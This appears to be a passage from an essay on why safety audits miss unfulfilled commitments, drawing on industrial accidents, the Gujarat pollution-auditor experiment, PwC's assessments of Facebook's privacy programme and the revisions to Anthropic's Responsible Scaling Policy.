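Several of these conditions existed at Chalk River in 2006. The operators trusted their existing power supplies, and the licence was about to expire. But Rae and Alexander think these conditions exist in many organisations that work with dangerous systems, perhaps most of them. Finding them at a particular company is therefore little help in judging whether its audits miss unfulfilled commitments. They also call their claims about causes cautious hypotheses.

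Rae and Alexander's definition has a weakness when applied to audits, because a thorough audit of a plant that has kept all its promises also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. They chose not to define blindness by whether a belief is correct, because people can usually judge that only in hindsight. In their case studies, they avoided the difficulty by counting only activities connected with a cause of the accident. Where there has been no accident, one has to ask whether an unfinished commitment would have changed the auditor's conclusion, and one cannot tell that from the fact that beliefs stayed the same.

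They also had to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, because hindsight alone is not enough to tell an honest mistake from negligence. Their study shows that an honest failure to see problems could explain these cases, but not how often it is the right explanation.

### What auditors passed over at Longford and Buncefield

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. Most of the state was without gas for about two weeks. A flow of warm oil had stopped, leaving a heat exchanger so cold that its steel turned brittle. When workers restarted the flow, the exchanger broke and released a cloud of flammable vapour.

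Esso scheduled a hazard and operability study of this part of the plant for 1995 but never carried it out. In such a study, a team works through the equipment and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell too far. The plan was internal, so it was a weaker promise than one made to a regulator, but it was a specific safety measure that remained undone for three years.

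About six months before the explosion, a team from Esso's parent company, Exxon, assessed Esso's safety management system favourably. But the Royal Commission that investigated the accident thought that administering the system had become an end in itself, and that the effort spent on maintaining it had drawn attention away from what was happening in the plant. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *Lessons from Longford* (2000), concluded that auditing has to be good enough to discover bad news and get it to the top of the company.

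Longford fits the view well, but it also shows that an auditor might have found the failure just by asking about the specific measure Esso had said it would carry out, rather than about its procedures. That measure was a hazard study, which would have left a report. An auditor who asked whether Esso had a procedure for hazard studies could have been satisfied with the answer, but one who asked to see the study for this plant would have learned that there wasn't one, without having to inspect the plant.

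Britain's Health and Safety Executive described a similar habit after an overflowing storage tank led to a fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005. Its 2011 report, which Allford quotes in *The process safety audit*, said that audits had concentrated on whether systems were in place, had not tested their quality and, most importantly, "did not check whether they were being used or were effective". An independent panel had already made much the same criticism of the audits BP carried out before the Texas City explosion.

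Among the lessons of Buncefield, however, the regulator put two ahead of auditing: understanding the risks of a major accident and the equipment that controls them, and having a culture in which people notice warning signs. A company without these would probably have gained little from a better audit.

### Two studies of how audits fail

Single accidents can mislead, so Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, collected investigators' criticisms of audits from 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, such as that a proper audit would have revealed a corroded pipe. From these they worked out what investigators expect audits to achieve and where the audits had fallen short. They identified nine kinds of failure in four groups, each of which relates to a different step in getting an unfinished commitment remedied.

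| What the audit should have provided | How it fell short | Condition for detection most affected |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate understanding of threats | Auditors misjudged how much a threat mattered | The gap is classed as a breach |
| Timely action | Known problems went on getting worse | The finding reaches someone who can act |
| Effective management of problems | People were confused about the audit's purpose and scope | The commitment is on the list and sampled |
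| Enough attention to threats | Auditors neglected critical hazards, put paperwork before operations, or praised performance while missing the danger | The test reaches the work itself |

Only the last group directly supports the claim that auditors examine the system instead of the work. Misjudged threats and neglected warnings can occur even when auditors examine the right things. In a conference paper for chemical engineers, Gyenes describes one accident of each kind. In one, managers took no action on findings that could have served as early warnings. In the other, at a chemical plant, internal and external auditors both missed flaws in how the company identified hazards. Changing what auditors examine might have helped in the second case but not in the first.

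In the other study, *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined corrective actions, the steps that an audit report asks managers to take. Only about 16 per cent of 327 corrective actions were strongly connected to the hazard in the audit question, according to TapRooT's *Do your audits identify critical safety issues?* The rest had a weaker connection or none. If the question is whether guards protect workers from a machine, for instance, a weakly connected action might be to update the register of machines.

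This is the best available figure for the claim that audits lead to activity that has little effect on the hazard. However, an action only weakly connected to the hazard may be proper if the guards were in place and only the register was wrong. The figure is also not a detection rate, because it covers only what the auditors wrote down and cannot show how many unfinished measures they overlooked.

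Hutchinson told Kell that auditors in a later study spoke at length about sites that staff had dressed up for the day, almost like a theatre. The auditors said they sometimes had to accept evidence that technically satisfied the question although they knew something was not quite right. Tidying a site before a visit is evasion only if someone is hiding unfinished work from the auditor. But an auditor bound by a checklist may have to pass a commitment that a colleague with more freedom would question.

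### What accident reports can and cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from accidents, and investigators do not write long reports on plants where nothing happened. Engineering X's *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, for example, compares twelve disasters, including Longford and Buncefield. This comparison can show what the disasters had in common, but not whether plants that avoided disaster had the same features.

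Suppose that auditors had concentrated on paperwork before 35 of the 44 accidents, or about 80 per cent. We could not infer anything about the cause from this figure if auditors also concentrate on paperwork at 80 per cent of the plants that never have a major accident. There is some reason to expect that they do. Le Coze and Dupré cite the psychologist Nick Pidgeon's point that the background conditions found in disasters would apply to any modern organisation, successful or not.

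No one has counted the failures that audits prevented. If an auditor at Longford had asked for the missing study in 1996 and Esso had then carried it out, there might have been no explosion, and so no Royal Commission or book. The audit would have left only a line in a file. A collection of accident reports omits these successes, so it makes auditing look worse than it is, by an unknown amount.

Hindsight adds to the problem. Once investigators know that a heat exchanger broke, the missing study of that equipment looks like the obvious thing to ask for. An auditor six months earlier would have seen it among hundreds of other items, some of which were also late. When investigators write that an audit should have found something, they are often right that it could have, but they rarely say what the auditor would have had to skip to look there. How they describe the accident also matters. In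 *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) presented an accident in three ways to see how framing, language and style affect the solutions readers propose, and they argue that these choices can strongly influence how people interpret what happened.

Evidence from sources other than accidents reflects less badly on audits. Allford reports a survey of large multinational companies by the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body. All of the companies said that their auditors observed work or inspected equipment as well as reading documents, and all but one said that their auditors also interviewed staff. This contradicts the simplest version of the view, in which auditors never look at work or equipment. However, the companies were describing their own practice, and an auditor can visit a plant without checking whether the company has done what it promised.

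Le Coze and Dupré also mention a study from the late 1990s by Chaplin and Hale, who followed a petrochemical company as it introduced a commercial safety rating system. Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about the value of audits, but they thought the system suited organisations used to bureaucratic paperwork and would be less likely to work where people constantly have to improvise.

The Chalk River case raises problems for both sides. The 2006 inspectors looked mainly at AECL's processes, which is what critics of system audits object to, yet they found the gap. Talisman International mainly recommended more formal processes, which by Power's argument would produce tidier records without changing the pumps. This objection applies to a tracking system alone, but not to the independent checks of installed equipment that Talisman also recommended.

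The usual complaint that auditors care only about compliance is much less serious for safety commitments than for a plant's overall safety. According to Allford, regulators and investigators commonly hold that operators prefer to check whether reality matches what they say they do, when they ought to check whether it matches what they should do. This matters for overall safety because a company can follow a bad procedure faithfully. But an auditor of commitments needs to find out whether the company did what it said it would do. The auditors at Buncefield did not find this out, because they confirmed that a system existed without checking whether anyone used it. A narrow compliance audit that compared each promise with the finished work would be a large improvement.

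### What random inspections achieved in California

The best evidence that safety checks can work comes from a natural experiment in California, where the workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from workplaces in high-hazard industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (*Science*, 2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs.

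Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit workplaces after a complaint or an accident. Those workplaces are already worse than average, and some would improve without a visit. Because chance decided which workplaces were inspected, the three researchers could attribute the difference between inspected and uninspected workplaces to the inspection. Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that checks only provide comfort.

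It is less of a problem for the narrower claim about management systems. The inspectors were government officials who visited workplaces and could impose penalties, so the study supports inspecting the work under legal authority. It does not test what happens when a head-office team reviews a safety manual.

The 9.4 per cent also does not measure the share of hazards that the inspectors found. If an inspector finds 90 per cent of the hazards at a workplace and the employer corrects a tenth of those, the visit removes 9 per cent of the hazards. An inspector who finds only 10 per cent gets the same result if the employer corrects nine tenths of them. If each hazard causes the same number of injuries, both visits reduce injuries by 9 per cent, although the first inspector is nine times better at detection. Employers may also correct hazards because they fear a second visit, which lowers injuries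 even if the inspector found nothing.

Injuries are a particularly poor measure for the most important commitments. A saw without a guard may injure someone within months, but AECL's unconnected pumps injured nobody in the two years they stayed unconnected, and probably would have injured nobody in twenty years. Injuries could therefore fall after an audit that missed every unfinished measure of this kind.

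### Starting from the hazard

If auditors find little because they start from the management system, they could start from a possible major accident instead. SHP Online, a trade publication, describes a "deep dive" audit that does this and checks whether the particular barriers against the accident are working. It takes about three days, compared with up to three weeks for a regular audit of the management system, and is meant to complement the regular audit. SHP Online claims that the deep dive identifies problems the regular audit would miss. This is plausible, but figures from plants that had undergone both audits would make the claim more convincing.

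At Chalk River, such an auditor might have asked what would power pumps 4 and 5 after a severe earthquake, then followed the cable from the emergency supply. With an electrician's help, the auditor could have discovered in an afternoon that the starters were missing, regardless of their status in AECL's tracking system.

This undercuts the strongest form of Power's argument, because auditors don't have to stop at the records. They still have a reason to stop there, since going further takes time. A refinery may have hundreds of possible accidents, and spending three days on each would take years, so someone has to choose a few. If the site manager chooses, the auditor may spend three days checking the best-maintained barrier on the site.

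## The view that auditors lack independence

A manager who can steer an auditor towards the best-maintained barrier has some control over the result, and has more if the company also chose the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire them. Internal auditors can be in a similar position, because the executives whose departments they examine may later decide whether to promote them. On this view, such auditors miss unfinished commitments because they look less hard, give managers the benefit of the doubt and raise problems less forcefully, though they may never write anything they believe to be false.

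Suppose ten auditors are equally honest, but five read promises strictly and five generously. When a company says it has "addressed" a fault, the strict auditors ask to see the repair, while the generous ones accept a plan for it. If companies tend to rehire auditors who record fewer findings, the generous five will gradually get most of the work. Recorded failures will fall, although no auditor has lied or changed their standards.

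Auditors may also become partial without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that people psychologically cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### Three kinds of independence

Auditors have independence of appointment if the people they audit do not choose, pay, promote or dismiss them. They have independence of information if they can learn what the company promised and did without relying on its managers' account. They have independence of escalation if they are entitled to take a finding to the top of the organisation, or to a regulator, and get an answer.

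An auditor can have one of these without the others. A government inspector who sees only the records that a company hands over has independence of appointment but not of information. A company engineer may know exactly which alarms aren't wired but have no way to reach anyone above the plant manager.

Each kind of independence matters at a different stage of detection. Auditors who depend on managers for information may never learn that a commitment exists, and may test only what the managers show them. Auditors who depend on managers for their next contract may test less thoroughly or hesitate to call a gap a breach. Auditors without independence of escalation may fail to get the work finished, even if they do everything else well.

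The complaint about information overlaps with the procedural view, since an auditor who works only from the company's list has no independent information. But the independence view also offers a reason why auditors accept such lists. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has little to gain from searching a regulator's archive for promises the client has forgotten.

### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

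The best evidence on auditor appointment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

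The court had included some safeguards. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often did not take all the readings.

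With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers took 473 plants and put a random half of them under a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
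- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more.

The other plants hired their own auditors as before. Late in the second year, the engineers re-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors that they might.

When plants hired the auditors, re-checks found about 44 per cent of readings over the legal limit, but the auditors reported only about 16 per cent of readings over it. When the researchers assigned the auditors, the figures were about 39 and 33 per cent. On balance, auditors failed to report almost two thirds of the excessive readings under the first arrangement and about a seventh under the second. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

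The pattern of the errors suggests made-up readings more than careless ones. For suspended particles in chimney gas, 73 per cent of the readings reported by auditors the plants had hired were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. In the re-checks, only 19 per cent of readings fell in that range. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors more widely.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new arrangement than under the other. This is good evidence that the new arrangement changed what auditors reported and did not simply attract more honest firms. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the re-check reading from the auditor's, shows a difference in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant within firms.

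About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

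The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, so these plants had little reason to fear an accurate report.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the re-checks or the money. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible for it at the same time. The experiment therefore supports changing the whole arrangement more strongly than changing only who picks the auditor.

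### What carries over to unfinished commitments

An auditor who invents a pollution reading does so knowingly, which is closer to evasion than to honest non-completion, where the auditor may not know that anything is missing. Better incentives can make people report what they know, but cannot by themselves reveal a promise that everyone has forgotten, so there is little reason to expect an 80 per cent improvement in finding unfinished commitments.

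The incentive to skip checks carries over more easily to audits of safety commitments. An auditor in Gujarat who skipped a measurement had to make up a number, but an auditor of commitments who skips a visit can cite a signed work order, which many audit procedures accept as evidence. Low fees, which could lead to dishonest reports in Gujarat, can therefore lead to honest but mistaken reports in audits of commitments.

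Judging whether a company kept a commitment also leaves more room for partiality than checking whether a pollution reading is over the limit. An auditor who finds half the work done must decide what the company promised, and one who wants to keep the client can sincerely settle on the more generous interpretation. Dependence on the client could therefore matter more for commitments than for pollution readings, but this was not tested in Gujarat.

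In the emissions study, plants responded to accurate reports where the regulator was likely to punish them. Making auditors independent may therefore not be enough if the regulator rarely acts on late commitments, because a company could read the auditor's accurate findings and still leave the work for another year.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. They also suggest that auditors with a reputation to protect may report more honestly, even when the companies they audit hire them. PwC, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had such a reputation when it assessed Facebook's privacy programme.

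### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer privacy regulator, over its claims about users' privacy. The final order is dated 27 July 2012 (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 2012). It required Facebook to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme, with "regular testing or monitoring" of its safeguards, according to the text quoted by the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2018). Facebook also had to obtain regular assessments from an independent outside professional. The order was binding, so these commitments were also legal requirements.

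David Vladeck, who then headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure Google and Facebook were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, compared this expectation with the redacted reports and called the audits "woefully inadequate".

Her main objection was to the method, which accountants call an attestation. Managers assert that the company has a suitable programme and choose the criteria for judging it. The assessor then checks whether the assertion holds. PwC (2017) addressed its report to Facebook's management and described its task as examining "Management's Assertion". Facebook (2015) told the FTC that nine assertions defined its programme and 61 controls supported them.

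Gray argued that the FTC's privacy cases usually arose from problems that a company had overlooked or not adequately disclosed, and seldom from intentional wrongdoing. An assessor who starts from what managers assert will rarely discover what the managers have missed. The same problem arises when a company fails to complete a safety commitment without intending to deceive anyone. Gray also found no sign that the assessors had listed privacy promises that the companies made outside their official policies, so they might have missed a promise that an executive made in a speech.

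PwC tested controls rather than only repeating what managers told it, and Facebook (2013) called the first examination "exhaustive". Gray worked from heavily redacted copies and could not see the contracts between the companies and their assessors, so PwC may have done work she could not have known about.

In the first assessment, PwC tested Facebook's partnerships with Microsoft and Research in Motion, the maker of BlackBerry phones, and found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether the companies followed its data policies. This passage was blacked out in the public copy of the report. Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) reports that the public learned of the finding only from a letter Facebook sent to Senator Ron Wyden in October 2018. In the letter, Facebook called the remark an "exception" to a positive assessment, according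 to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*.

Wyden pointed out that these were Facebook's "own, handpicked auditors", in a statement quoted by ETCentric's *Facebook Fails to Police Device Makers' Use of Personal Data*. But the auditors had put the criticism in writing, which is some evidence of independence. They did not think it serious enough to change their overall conclusion that the programme was working.

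The FTC's questions about the assessments also went through Facebook. In 2015 the agency wrote to Facebook, asking that PwC verify how far its assessment had covered companies Facebook had bought. Because the letter had gone to Facebook, which PwC called "our client", PwC addressed its answer to Facebook to pass on. It also offered to speak to FTC staff directly. PwC explained that the assessment excluded affiliates that operated independently, except where they used controls from Facebook's own programme. The FTC had to write again in 2017 to clarify the scope of the next assessment.

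PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy in the two years to February 2017, as quoted in Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018). Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the leak. An assessor with independent access to complaints and internal investigations would not have had to rely on Facebook to disclose it.

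In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about how much they could control their data. It also alleged that Facebook had not maintained a reasonable privacy programme, partly because it did too little to screen and police outside app developers. Facebook settled, agreeing to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

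According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, the assessments had not prompted the FTC to act. Nor did an assessment prompt its action against Google, whose privacy programme PwC also approved in 2012. The FTC took Google to court after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. The journalists' information did not depend on Google's description of its own programme. Vladeck later told MLex that the FTC would probably write such orders differently now.

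The Facebook case is good evidence that an outside assessor needs independent information, but weaker evidence that it matters who appoints the assessor. An assessor chosen by the FTC might have reached the same conclusion from the same management assertions. Critics of management-system audits could also fairly cite the case in support of their view.

### The assessments after 2020

The new order barred the assessor from relying primarily on the assertions of Facebook's managers. Facebook still proposed a candidate, but now submitted the name for approval to the FTC, the Department of Justice and an independent privacy committee of its board. The consulting firm Protiviti (2021) did the first assessment and sent a copy of its report to the committee.

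In a covering letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) said the report was more than 230 pages long and that the committee had met the assessor four times in six months. Protiviti found that Facebook had established "the key foundational elements necessary for an effective program", but also identified "gaps and weaknesses", as the order required it to.

Supporters of independence would predict this apparent improvement, but too much else had changed to credit it to independence. Facebook's rebuilt privacy programme was only six months old, and a new programme is likely to have more gaps. The order also told the assessor to look for gaps, so even a firm no more independent than PwC would probably have listed some.

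It is also hard to tell how much effect the findings had. MLex reported in *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* that an FTC spokeswoman declined to comment on what the agency would do about them. In a later dispute with the agency, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, maintained that the assessment had affirmed its programme and that it had already addressed the findings (Meta, 2024).

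### Independent checkers who also fail

The main objection to this view is that independent people miss unfinished commitments too. At Chalk River, the regulator's inspectors noticed the gap but did not report a possible violation. AECL's own Safety Review Committee recognised the gap's importance but could not get the managers to hurry. The FTC was independent of Facebook and received PwC's first report in 2013, but PwC's remark about phone makers did not prompt the FTC's later action.

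These cases show that auditors can notice a gap without being independently appointed, and that independent appointment doesn't guarantee the gap will be fixed. Independence could still make a difference overall. In Gujarat, where the researchers could compare hundreds of plants, changing the auditors' position made a large difference on average.

A supporter can also reply that the Safety Review Committee lacked independence of escalation. That is a fair description, but if supporters can attribute every missed commitment to a lack of some kind of independence, the view can't be used to predict anything. It is useful only if they say in advance which kind is missing and what the auditor would otherwise have done.

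An independent auditor can also know less about the plant. A randomly assigned outsider may need weeks to learn how a complicated plant works, while an internal engineer already knows which jobs tend to fall behind schedule. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Longer assignments would help, but they also give auditors and managers time to become friends.

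Regulators can get more information from audits and improve how problems are escalated without replacing the auditor. Gray proposed that assessors report directly to the FTC, and pointed to a 2014 case in which the agreement gave FTC staff access to an outside monitor's employees and working papers. The company could still choose the monitor but could no longer control what the regulator learned from the work.

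### How to test the view against the others

The most direct test would be for a regulator to take several hundred closed commitments from different plants and give each to two auditors, one hired by the company and one assigned at random and paid from a common fund. Both would get the same list, hours and instructions. They would record what they saw and, separately, whether they thought the company had kept its commitment. Another team would then physically verify every item.

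The regulator could repeat the comparison with a fuller list, a written completion test for each commitment, or an instruction to examine the work instead of the procedures. The four views predict different results:

| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| Assigned auditors find more unfinished work than hired ones, with the same list and instructions | Auditors lack independence |
| Both groups miss about the same amount, and both improve with a fuller list and more inspection | Auditors sample incomplete lists and rarely inspect the work |
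| Both groups see the same facts but disagree about what counts as finished, until they get a completion test | The parties disagreed about what was promised |
| Both groups carefully approve the procedures and miss the unfinished work, until someone tells them to examine the work | Audits examine management systems instead of completed work |

The direction of auditors' errors can help distinguish partiality from disagreement about what a commitment means. If the wording is the problem, hired auditors should be too strict about as often as assigned ones, whereas partial auditors' readings should lean towards the company. More than one view could be right.

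The California study of randomly assigned inspections cannot settle the question because government inspectors carried out all of them. The Gujarat experiment comes closest, but its auditors measured pollution, not whether commitments had been kept.

Unfinished commitments may be rare, which would make the two groups of auditors hard to compare. If 4 per cent of commitments are unfinished, a sample of 500 contains about 20. If the hired auditors found 8 of these and the assigned auditors found 12, the difference could easily be chance. The regulator could add commitments that it already knows to be unfinished, without telling either group which they are. It would choose ones where a temporary measure controls the hazard. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

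## Unfulfilled commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks are too recent to have a record like that of nuclear commitments, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

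Most of the well-documented cases come from Anthropic, but that doesn't mean its record is the worst. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online with a changelog and has listed some of its own failures, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did. They could identify almost no unfulfilled commitments at a company that published one vague page and never revised it.

A company can break a commitment, withdraw it openly, or change it without telling readers what was removed. An auditor would record a commitment as unfulfilled only if it was still in force when the company missed it, whereas critics tend to describe all three cases as broken promises.

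### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels applied to models with more dangerous capabilities and required stricter safeguards. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own.

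Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training, or delay releasing a model, whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. While training and refining a model, it said it would test for the next level's dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

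These promises were supposed to have consequences. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic advised developers to set the expectation that missing a deadline would directly affect their ability to keep training models and ship products on time.

But Anthropic warned from the start that it would revise the policy. It compared the task to building an aeroplane while flying it, because the higher levels concerned systems that nobody had built yet. Its board would have to approve any revision.

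### The shortfalls Anthropic reported in 2024

Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the policy on a public web page. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, it reported there that it had reviewed its own compliance and found four instances in which it had not met the full letter of the first version.

| What Anthropic had promised | What it did | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished the latest tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months and clarified its definition |
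| Test autonomy with placeholder tasks named in the policy | Used other tasks without amending the policy, which the text arguably required | Removed the ambiguity |
| Judge models by what they can do with the best known techniques | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as prompting the model to reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| Design tests that leave a sixfold safety buffer as models grow | Did not design the tests in one domain to do this | Replaced the figure with a more general requirement |

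The tests that finished three days late are an example of late completion. The missing techniques and buffer are closer to non-completion, because Anthropic finished those tests without doing everything it had promised. It had disclosed the missing techniques in an internal report on the model's capabilities, which is evidence against evasion.

Anthropic said that all four instances posed minimal risk and that the three extra days had let its teams produce better tests. The claim of minimal risk is plausible for the three-day delay, but the missing techniques are more worrying because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside critic's response to version 2.0, questioned Anthropic's reassurance and pointed out that Anthropic had earlier expected that it had substantially underestimated a model's abilities. But the critic also thought that better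 techniques would probably not have pushed the model over any threshold in the latest round.

In three of the four instances, Anthropic changed the policy's text. Doing so may have been sensible, since Anthropic had found that a three-month schedule made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. But changing the text also changes what later auditors look for. An auditor checking Anthropic against version 2.0 would no longer find a sixfold buffer among its commitments, so they would have no reason to ask whether anyone had ever built one.

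The critic, a careful reader who had the exact text, still misjudged what Anthropic had promised. Having already raised the substituted tasks with Anthropic, the critic made the more serious accusation that it had treated the ASL-3 threshold as a mere early warning. Another participant then checked the first version of the framework, which set the threshold at a 50 per cent success rate on tasks "listed in" an appendix, whose name was still in square brackets like a placeholder. The appendix itself seemed to describe a general kind of task and to list specific ones only as examples. The critic withdrew the accusation and apologised.

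According to a comment under the post, Anthropic said in the first version that it would publish a security-related list after a forthcoming report by RAND, a research organisation. This promise is missing from Anthropic's list of four. RAND published its report in late May 2024, but the list "never appeared". If that is right, Anthropic's own review missed an unfulfilled commitment. However, a single online comment is weak evidence, and Anthropic did publish an outline of its planned security controls with version 2.0.

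### The promise to define the next safety level

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. Anthropic explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the promise would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

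In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released the model without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4.

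Both sides were partly right. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it expected to need ASL-4 safeguards for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. But it left the safeguards themselves for "a future update" and, as Obsolete noted, omitted the detailed warning tests it had promised in 2023.

Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, but gave poor notice. On its web page, it announced the new commitment to reconsider thresholds without mentioning the one it replaced. Readers had to find the withdrawal in the changelog at the end of the policy document. Obsolete acknowledged only after publication that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy linked from the page.

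It is harder to tell whether Anthropic also broke the promise before withdrawing it. In 2023, it had set the deadline at the point in training when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests. If Claude Opus 4 reached that point before 31 March, Anthropic missed the deadline while the commitment was still in force. An outsider would need the dates of the training run and the test results to settle this. Anthropic could also argue that there was no such thing as an "ASL-3 model" after October 2024, when it redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards rather than a class of models.

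Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release. The threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. They now also excluded all other sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the dangers it associated with ASL-3 did not depend much on whether a few employees could steal a model. It recorded the change and gave this reason in its changelog, but described the change as a "minor revision" on the web page. An auditor who tested Anthropic's security on release day would have used the new wording, and so could not have recorded a finding for a protection the company had dropped days earlier.

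Obsolete also reported a missed deadline outside the framework. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to account, and consults it before changing the RSP. According to a *TIME* article based on Anthropic's incorporation documents and information from its general counsel, the trust was to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors. This suggests that the appointments were late, though a list of directors does not show who appointed them.

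### The end of the promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect that day, dropped this commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

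Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the world could end up less safe than if that company had carried on. Its premise is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. After such a pause, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced systems and to influence the rest of the industry.

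In a post on the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real. And one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for higher levels. RAND had described its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

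Williams and Freund were mainly worried about the change at first, but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that the promise had never been unconditional. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it added a footnote widening this exception to cover a competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep.

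They also see drawbacks to dropping the promise. While it stood, Anthropic would have attracted intense scrutiny if it had released a model without adequate safeguards. Publishing a report that admits to a high risk will not attract the same scrutiny. Many readers had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund also note that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

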